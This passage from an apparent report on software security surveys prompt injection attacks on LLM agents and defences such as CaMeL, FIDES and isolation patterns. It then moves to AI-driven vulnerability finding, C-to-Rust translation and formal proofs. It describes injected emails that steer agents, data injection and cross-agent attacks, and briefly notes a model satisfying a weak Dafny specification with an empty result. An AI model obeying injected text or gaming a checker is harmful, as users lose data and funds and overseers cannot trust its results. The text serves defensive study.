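The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one continuous sequence of text. Willison (2025), who named this attack prompt injection, says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he took the name from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel with that guarantee. A developer can put marks around the email and train the model to treat everything between them as data, but nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.

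A filter for malicious instructions has to interpret text in context, because many instructions in outside text are harmless and even necessary. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells the shopper to log in first. The same instruction in a customer review would be suspicious. Telling the two apart requires working out who probably wrote the text, what the user wants, and what would happen if the agent complied, which is close to the open-ended job of a security reviewer.

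In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two defences that rely on careful prompting, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers beat every defence they faced.

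These attackers had advantages that a real attacker may lack, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how often criminals would break it. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models do better, though people can still fool them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would need 139 of them for an even chance of at least one success:

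1 − 0.995^139 ≈ 0.50

This is only a rough guide because real attempts vary in skill and difficulty, but sending 139 emails costs almost nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that competitions of this kind continued through August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

### A program written before anyone opens the email

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that prompt injection in an agent with tools is an authorization problem rather than a content problem. On this view, a designer should put a reference monitor in front of the tools.

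The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the work between a planner model that sees the user's request but no outside text and a reader model that processes outside text but has no tools.

Suppose Anna tells her assistant: "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him the March report." The planner turns this into a short program, roughly like this:

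```
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", mail, EmailAddress)
report = get_file("March report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner writes the program before the reader opens the email and never sees the email's contents. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. If the email contains an instruction to delete Anna's files, the reader may be fooled, but it has no tool for deleting files, and the program has no line that deletes them.

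The attacker can still try to replace the address with their own, which meets the program's requirement that the reader's answer be an email address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design. To counter it, CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from a value inherits its tags.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
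|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Whoever sent the email | Anna and the sender |
| `address` | The email, by way of the reader | Anna and the sender |
| `report` | Anna's files | Anna, Bob and Carol |

The interpreter checks a policy before each action. Suppose the policy for `send_email` is that every recipient must already have permission to read the attachment. The interpreter sends the report if the reader returns Bob's office address, but stops and prompts Anna if it returns a stranger's.

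It also stops if Bob has given a new private address, because the policy can't distinguish that from a stranger's. This is a false rejection like those of a sound program checker, except that a person can overrule it. If the email makes the reader return Carol's address, the report goes to Carol without warning because she is allowed to read it, so the attacker has caused a mistake but hasn't obtained the report.

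CaMeL's name comes from "capabilities", its term for these tags. Unlike references in a capability-safe language, the tags describe a value and don't themselves give code access to anything. The trusted computing base consists of the interpreter, the policies and the code that attaches the tags. It doesn't include the reader, so a developer can use a small, easily fooled model as the reader without letting outsiders add actions. The planner still has to understand Anna correctly, but a stranger's email can't influence it.

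### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with attacks planted in the data. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The first version reported 67% with CaMeL, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) still uses that figure.

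*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports less success with an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool has run, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which AgentDojo doesn't supply by default.

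In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added those descriptions and tested newer models. They split each AgentDojo task among several agents, one of which directed the others. They set no policies, so the fixed program was the only protection. The table shows how often 949 planted attacks succeeded against each model.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data channel |
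|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Suppose one agent summarises a database and sends a second agent the message "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The second agent's planner treats the whole message as its user's request, including any instructions that an attacker hid in the database. The system as a whole then breaks CaMeL's rules even though each agent follows them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing data from a tool.

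On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models. The separate data channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

All these tests used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, a practice that Nasr and colleagues criticise. If CaMeL's interpreter is correct, no email can add a line to the program, however cleverly it is written, so the use of fixed attacks matters less for that part of the protection. It matters more for attacks that work through the program's existing lines, because stopping those depends on the policies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that most published results for defences of this type don't come from tests in which attackers knew the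 defence and planned around it.

### Six simpler patterns

CaMeL needs its own interpreter, but a developer building an agent for one purpose can often use something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

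| Pattern | What the agent can no longer do | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | See the results of its actions | The choice from a fixed list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | Add or swap actions after it starts reading | The content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Let one document affect how it reads another | The answer about the attacker's own document |
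| Dual model | Read outside text with the model that has tools | The values the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | Take a step outside the program | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Look back at the user's wording when it writes the answer | The database query it made from that wording |

The map-reduce pattern suits a job like finding this month's invoices in a folder. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result with a fake invoice.

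Limiting an agent to a fixed list of tools gives little protection if the tools are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The plan also has to fix, or at least limit, the files and the destination.

Programming agents lose more under these constraints. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a second model reads outside code and documentation and passes the agent only a bare list of functions in a strict format, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. An attacker would have trouble fitting an instruction into that list, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

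Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents for a specific purpose can be secure, but that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their view is similar to LangSec's advice about input languages.

### Labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft researchers have tried to preserve more of an agent's flexibility. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, in which the planner chooses one step at a time and doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both:

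{Ann, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dana} = {Ben, Carl}

Trust combines similarly, so anything that draws on an untrusted source becomes untrusted. Once the planner has read untrusted text, it can no longer take consequential actions, such as making a payment. It also can't send data to anyone outside the list of permitted readers.

With these rules alone, an ordinary agent would become nearly useless after opening its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner and supplies only a name for it, which the planner can pass to other tools. When a task requires information from the text, the planner can query an isolated model and restrict the possible answers.

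Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The planner receives only a yes or no on whether there is a request, so an attacker can influence it by only a single bit. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names into a hidden value, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A designer still has to track the total number of bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers allow 2^20, or about a million, combinations.

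Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed type of attack. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of harmless tasks. Adding the same policies reduced that to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies doubled to 16 points.

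Some of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. Under FIDES's policies, the agent can't make a payment after reading an untrusted bill, even though the user asked it to.

### Restrictions in products

Companies have shipped blunter restrictions. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, it said the browser's agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. The same month, Anthropic added an optional sandbox to its programming agent, Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Google announced in December 2025 that it would limit Chrome's agent to websites related to the user's task and have it ask before making a purchase.

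These limits hold even if the model is completely fooled, provided the code that enforces them is separate from the model. They don't protect anything the agent is still allowed to access. An agent allowed to edit the project's folder can still put a harmful line into the project, and one allowed to use the user's webmail can still send a message from it.

### False content, policies and tired users

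An attacker who gives no instructions can still plant false data that the program may act on, such as a criminal's account number on an invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on agents running GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, and only CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all.

The two modes differ in how they treat decisions. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to pay a supplier $400 if the last email confirms delivery:

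```
if ask_reader("Does this confirm delivery?", mail, YesNo):
    pay("Northern Paper", 400)
```

The name and the amount come from Anna, so in normal mode the payment passes a policy that requires trusted values. But the email determines whether the payment happens, so a false confirmation is enough to trigger it. Strict mode also applies the email's tag to everything inside the `if`, so the policy blocks the payment even when the delivery is real.

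Decisions can also leak secrets. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, describe a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number. No value containing the secret leaves the program, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak either. Costa and colleagues decided that a rule strict enough to prevent it would block too much ordinary work.

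Somebody also has to write the policies. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect the rules for them to become inconsistent and hard to audit. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still struggles with the permission rules of Amazon's cloud service, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. Tallam and Miller also object that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, though a user may have pasted in text from a malicious website.

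When a policy can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. People who see many such questions start to approve them without reading. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the agent read harmless data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when it changes the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. This reduces the number of questions, but an attack can still succeed if the user answers one of them carelessly.

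CaMeL struggles most with tasks in which the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, although Costa and colleagues' broader definition covers about 20. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 new tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties. Designs that plan first, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent. Some filters did even worse because they treated the helpful instructions as attacks. Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defences they compared on GPT-4o ready for real use.

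A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, using a single plan with loops and alternatives for what might appear. The designer no longer has to foresee attacks, but the plan must cover the ways a legitimate task might go. These are easier to predict because websites aren't usually designed to be unpredictable, but the plan still fails when a shop redesigns its checkout page.

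### Better-trained models or more structure?

The case for training is that it places almost no burden on the user. A well-trained model can change its plan halfway through a task, follow a helpful instruction and ignore a harmful one, and nobody has to write policies. It may also detect that an invoice looks fake, which CaMeL's interpreter can't do. Training seems to be working, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier automated attack methods found no successful attacks against leading models.

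But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result for GPT-5.5 may only reflect the age of the benchmark's attacks, and *Climbing the Hill* also mentions an internal OpenAI model that reportedly finds attacks that succeed. Even if a model fails only once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who emails a million users will harm about 100 of them. Willison similarly calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

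Structural constraints give firmer but narrower guarantees. CaMeL can guarantee that an email adds no step to the plan, but not that the email is true. The smaller losses of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 suggest that such constraints become less of a burden as models improve, so better training helps with both approaches.

Safeguards should probably depend on how much harm an action could do. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should pass through a fixed plan and a policy, even if the agent then refuses some legitimate requests. A well-trained model with no power to act is usually enough for summaries, searches and drafts that a person will read. A company can sort its tools into these two groups before deploying the agent, because the sorting depends on what each tool can do rather than on what an attacker might write.

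## What does it cost to rebuild software this way, and can AI do the work?

Sorting an agent's tools into two groups takes little work, but moving a program to Rust, dividing it into sandboxes or proving it correct means reworking software that people already use. The same effort could instead go into finding and fixing flaws in existing programs one at a time. AI models made flaws much easier to find in 2026, which gives a fair test of how far that approach can go.

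### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose exploits Carlini and colleagues described. Anthropic also scans open-source software. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects. The other May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard that Alexander posted at the time, and the November figures come from the version Anthropic published on 2 November.

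| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is anything a model flags before a person has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real. This rate includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

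The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of the backlog may not need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports went out without independent review and may include false alarms.

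Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, uses a much lower figure. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, and calls the result "a staggering failure". The ledger is probably incomplete. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that it listed 202 fixes while the dashboard gave 421. Garrity also counts 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic, twice the ledger's number of fixes. Comparing 217 with all 37,966 candidates is unfair to the maintainers, who have never heard about most of those candidates. But even by the dashboard's figure, seven of every eight reported flaws have no patch.

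### Why patches lag behind

Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the report and design a fix that doesn't break programs relying on the old behaviour. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. At that rate, one person handling 20 such reports one at a time would finish the last patch after 40 weeks, and users would still have to install it.

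Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without a human check first. This removes the wait for that check but leaves maintainers with more reports to assess. In a sample of 97 serious findings from an early version, testers found 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known and one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. VulnCheck reports that its developers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Some of the disagreement is about whether a real bug endangers anyone. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer by September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while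 maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

Organisations that pay people to fix their code do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the shortage is of people who know a particular program and have time to work on it. AI can only partly relieve that shortage, because those people still have to decide whether a proposed patch is right.

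Developers will also have less time to fix serious flaws. Anthropic will publish those it reports from January 2027 onward after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for months no longer protects users.

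### Putting code out of reach

Patching has a deeper limit. As Rohlf (2026) writes in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, fixing even a critical flaw "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain". Rohlf, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to look for code that was exposed to strangers for no good reason. This approach takes less work than rewriting a program and doesn't require anyone to find a flaw.

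OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, had about 4,500 lines of experimental code for one kind of digital signature. Servers processed a client's key before checking whether the administrator allowed that type of key, so anyone on the internet could reach this code, even on servers that had excluded the algorithm. OpenSSH 10.5 made this check earlier, but a client could still declare a permitted type and send a key of a different type. A second gap let certificates reach signature-checking code too early. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the parser, where they apply to the type encoded in the key itself. The changes reduced the amount of code a stranger can reach before logging in by about a fifth, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026).

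Any flaw in that fifth is now much harder to exploit, whether or not anyone finds it. The first repair also shows why maintainers can't just accept patches as they arrive. It looked right until another skeptical review showed that the client controlled the label the server was checking.

The same project examined 25 programs and reported 493 issues. In 94 of them, a combination of settings silently turned off a protection. For example, four programs let administrators block a computer by name but compared the name with a numerical address when name lookups were off, so the rule never matched. Programs could refuse to start with such settings, which would remove this class of mistake with little effort. But the remaining four fifths of OpenSSH's exposed code has to stay reachable because people need it to log in.

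### A dollar a line

The most ambitious proposal for removing a class of flaws from old code is *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025). It proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source software into Rust before 2030. The organisation would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, starting with parsers, network software and system tools. The five-year budget is $98.15 million.

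| Purpose | Total ($ million) | Cents per line |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 69.9 | 70 |
| Grants to maintainers | 10 | 10 |
| Rent, legal work, travel and so on | 8.25 | 8 |
| AI services | 5 | 5 |
| Outside attackers and rewards for finding bugs | 5 | 5 |

The sums are correct, and the five cents for AI is plausible. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, five cents buys 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A line of code takes about ten tokens, so five cents would cover many attempts and test runs.

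Human checking is the main constraint. The budget includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations, and each would be responsible for 1.3 million lines a year for five years. That is about 6,000 lines per working day, or one every five seconds, which leaves no time to look at the original C. Automatic tests would have to do nearly all the checking, and Bradley and Sastry concede that even extensive tests may not be enough. They also want libraries that have few resources but good tests, which is an uncommon combination. The deadline makes this worse, since a five-year project could finish before 2030 only if it had begun by January 2025.

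They estimate savings of $2 billion. Their assumptions are that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, that a fix costs $3,000 and that 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory safety. Preventing one memory flaw then saves, on average,

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to prevent about 74,000 memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to that, at 1,000 per million lines. The project would break even at about 3,600 flaws, or 36 per million lines, so it would cover its cost even if the estimate were twenty times too high.

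The exploitation rate matters most because it accounts for $24,000 of the $27,000. VulnCheck's count gives that rate some support, since attackers have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. But most of those flaws became public only recently, and a few disasters account for most of the costs. Bradley and Sastry estimate that cleaning up after Heartbleed alone cost $500 million or more.

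### What a translator has to work out

Older translation tools, such as C2Rust, convert C by fixed rules. Suppose a C function adds up a row of numbers. It receives the address of the first number and a count. The first line below is how a rule-based tool would declare it in Rust, and the second is how a Rust programmer would:

```
unsafe fn sum(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32
fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32
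```

The first version behaves like the C program, including its memory errors, because it still follows a bare address. Translating a million lines this way leaves a reviewer with a million lines of unsafe code. In the second version, the reference carries the length of the row, and the language checks every access. But a translator can write this version only after establishing that `n` is the length of `a` in every call, which may not be written anywhere in the C code. Language models are good at guessing what the programmer intended from names and context.

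DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds research that combines AI with older methods. It aims to produce code like the second version, of the quality a skilled Rust programmer would write.

In 2025, Dehghan and colleagues presented Rustine, which translates C to Rust automatically. They tried it on 23 programs of 27 to 13,200 lines, and all the translations compiled. To check whether the translations behaved like the originals, they ran the programs' test suites on them, and 87% of the checks passed (1,063,099 of 1,221,192). Developers then needed 4.5 hours on average to finish a translation that had failed some tests. Rustine's translations contained fewer raw pointers and less unsafe code than those of six earlier systems. The tests ran only about 72% of the lines, so they could have missed mistakes in the rest.

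Projects have since become far larger. In July 2026, Bun's developers announced a port of the program, which runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust that covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Zig, like C, relies on the programmer to release memory correctly. The port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, so people can't have read much of the new code closely as it appeared. The speed is not much evidence of how much safer Bun became, which depends on how much of the new code is unsafe and what the tests would catch.

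A rewrite is easier to test because the old program can supply the expected output. A fuzzer can feed the same million files to the C and Rust versions of an image decoder and report every difference, without anyone having to write down what the decoder should do. But if a file makes the C version write past the end of a buffer, the Rust version should behave differently. Somebody has to separate the intended differences from the mistakes, and the files attackers care about are often among those that produce differences.

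### Authors nobody has to trust

An AI translator can be careless, or an attacker may have tampered with it. For memory safety this matters surprisingly little. A programmer can put this line at the top of a Rust library:

```
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

The compiler then rejects the library if it contains any unsafe code of its own. A reviewer who wants to know whether half a million machine-written lines are memory-safe can check for that one line, and then examine the compiler and the other libraries the code uses. The model's skill affects how often its code compiles, but the compiler rejects code that uses a stale pointer regardless of that skill. Proof-carrying code similarly lets a recipient check code mechanically without trusting whoever wrote it, which in this case is a language model.

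Machine-checked proofs can guarantee other properties, but so far their cost has kept them rare. seL4's proof took 20 person-years, which comes to roughly $700 per line of C at the salary Bradley and Sastry budget for a verification expert, plus benefits and taxes. If AI could write such proofs reliably, the cost might fall far enough to make them practical for ordinary software.

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and whatever the checker needs to confirm that the program meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver to fill in most steps of a proof, which probably explains much of the difference. On a related set of Dafny tasks, the best score had risen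 from 68% to 96% in about a year.

These scores are more than a year old, and current models very likely do better. The tasks are also mostly small, whereas the ten agents that built lean-zip in 2026 verified the main parts of a compression library. Proof writing suits AI well because the checker definitively accepts or rejects each proof, so a model can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

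No checker gives a definite answer about whether the specification is right. Here is a sorting program in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires the result to be in ascending order. The program throws the numbers away and returns an empty list, which is in order, so Dafny accepts it. The specification also needed to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input:

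```
  ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)
```

A human programmer is unlikely to write the empty version by accident. A model that makes thousands of attempts to satisfy a checker may well find such a shortcut, and if the same model wrote the specification, it may have left the same requirement out of both the specification and the program. VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, tests specifications separately, and the best model produced a good one for only about half of its 189 tasks. People can write the specification themselves and leave the program and proof to the AI. They can also test a specification by checking deliberately broken programs against it, such as the one above, to see whether any pass. Thinking of those programs takes some of the imagination that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary, but it involves thinking about what the software is for rather than who might attack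 it.

### What a rewrite can break

A faithful translation from C to Rust preserves mistakes in logic. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. If a Rust version behaved exactly like the C version, it would accept the same forged certificate, and every test that compared the two would pass.

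Rewriting software also adds mistakes. In October 2025, Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced many of its basic C commands with Rust versions. The new `date` command had an option that should have printed when a file last changed, but it printed the current time instead. A script that looks for software updates relied on that option, so some computers stopped checking for updates automatically and missed security patches until Ubuntu's developers fixed the bug. This happened even though human programmers had written the new command and it was memory-safe throughout.

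Somebody then has to maintain the translated code. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for 20 years may not know Rust, and would have to judge security reports about code that no person wrote. Bradley and Sastry set aside grants and staff to help maintainers switch. But if the maintainer declines, there will be two versions of the library, and many users will stay with the old one. A shortage of people who understand the code slowed patching in the first place, and a translation could make that shortage worse.

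### New code before old

The strongest economic objection to rebuilding existing software comes from Google's experience with Android. Bradley and Sastry cite Android because the share of its vulnerabilities that involve memory safety fell from 76% to 24% in six years. But Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, so the drop is better evidence for that approach than for rebuilding old code.

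Vander Stoep and his colleague Alex Rebert explained in 2024 why this works. Most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix them. If the number of remaining flaws falls by the same proportion every year, a line that started with density d₀ has, after t years,

d(t) = d₀ × e^(−λt)

Five-year-old code has an estimated 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If that density decays exponentially, the decay rate λ is between 0.24 and 0.40 a year, and ten-year-old code has about 12 to 55 times fewer. Writing a new line in Rust therefore prevents far more vulnerabilities than translating an old one, and nobody has to write the same code twice.

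The same decay weakens the savings estimate for the Great Refactor. If new code has 740 flaws per million lines and the translated libraries are ten years old, those libraries would have between 13 and 64 memory flaws left per million lines. The project breaks even at 36, which is within that range. This is only a rough guide, since some old libraries were never examined much and still change often.

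The decay reflects how quickly people found flaws, but an AI model can search neglected code that nobody had the patience to read. In the study that covered OpenSSH, Claude found two settings that together made a server accept clients without the required certificates, and they had been in the software for 21 years. If attackers can find old flaws easily, each remaining flaw is more dangerous than it used to be. If maintainers can patch them quickly, old code will become safer without a rewrite, but the Glasswing figures give little reason to expect quick patches from projects run by volunteers.

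Writing new code in a safe language is the easiest of these choices to defend, because somebody has to write the code anyway. Parsers and decoders are probably the best old programs to translate. They read untrusted data, their memory flaws are often serious, and developers can compare the output of the C and Rust versions on millions of files. A large old program with few tests and one overworked maintainer is a poor candidate, and a sandbox would protect its users sooner.

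## Which attacks must a reviewer still anticipate?

Translating a program into a safer language doesn't fix its logic errors, so someone still has to look for them. Designers can make that job easier by leaving very little code to read. The review of Pvote, a voting program from the University of California, Berkeley, is the closest thing to a direct test of how much easier.

### Three bugs hidden in a voting program

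Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote, the voting program described in *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features* (2007), to protect elections from the people who write voting machine software. A dishonest programmer can hide a flaw that moves votes, and reviewers could easily miss it in a program as long as the one in the Diebold AccuVote TS, a commercial machine with more than 31,000 lines of code. Pvote has 460 lines, written in a small subset of the programming language Python.

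Yee moved most of the work out of the voting machine. Before the election, other software draws every screen, assembles every spoken message and saves them in a ballot file that officials can publish. The machine only has to show the images, play the recordings, respond to touches and record the vote. The ballot file also contains simple instructions, such as which candidate to select when the voter touches a certain part of the screen. The language of these instructions cannot refer to the date or time.

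Officials usually test voting machines before an election by casting at least one vote for each candidate and checking the totals. This test can't catch a machine that counts correctly until election day and then miscounts. A Pvote ballot file can't make the machine do this, so a reviewer has to look for time-dependent behavior only in Pvote's 460 lines and the software beneath them. That software includes the Python interpreter, which is far larger than Pvote. Yee suggests using a version of the interpreter released before the voting system was designed, because an insider could hardly have rigged it for an election.

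Yee made other choices to help the reviewer. He left the images in the ballot file uncompressed because compression would have added code to review, so a sample ballot with five contests takes up 69 megabytes. The file stores each candidate's name as one recording and reuses it in every message. With 30 candidates and four kinds of message, somebody has to listen to 30 + 4 = 34 recordings instead of 30 × 4 = 120. But a person still has to decide whether a recording or a screen is misleading, and Yee says no design can remove that judgement.

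Five computer scientists reviewed Pvote over three days in March 2007, with three or four present each day. They found no bugs in the original program, but they found mistakes in the document explaining why it was secure. Three of them had inspected commercial voting systems before. Two had more confidence in Pvote than in the comparable parts of those systems, and the third wanted more time. The review took 11 reviewer-days. At the same number of lines per day, reviewing the Diebold code would take about 740 reviewer-days, or roughly three years of one person's work.

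The reviewers also examined a version with deliberate bugs. David Wagner, who worked on the experiment with Yee, described the arrangements in a message that appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). He and Yee told the reviewers that there was at least one bug in a marked 100-line region of the module that tracks the voter's page and selections. They asked the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, but promised truthful answers to factual questions that the reviewers could have checked mechanically. Wagner says they chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election test. For example, a bug that appears only when a voter cancels one choice and makes another could survive because the test may never include that sequence.

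Yee had hidden three bugs, and the reviewers found two. Three bugs are far too few to estimate a detection rate reliably (the 95% interval for two out of three is about 9% to 99%). But the result shows that experts can overlook a serious flaw in a very short program even after being told to expect one. Yee concluded that Pvote itself hadn't received enough scrutiny for full confidence. Without the hidden bugs, the clean result for the original program would have looked more reassuring than it was.

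A program this small can be checked by other methods, as the thirty lines of `Purse` could. If a page has ten places to touch, there are a million sequences of six touches, and a computer can try them all. It needs a rule for judging the results, and Yee supplies several, such as that the recorded selections must match the voter's. He describes security as "correctness despite threats", and he states his rules without mentioning what a cheat might do.

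### Reviewers of ordinary code

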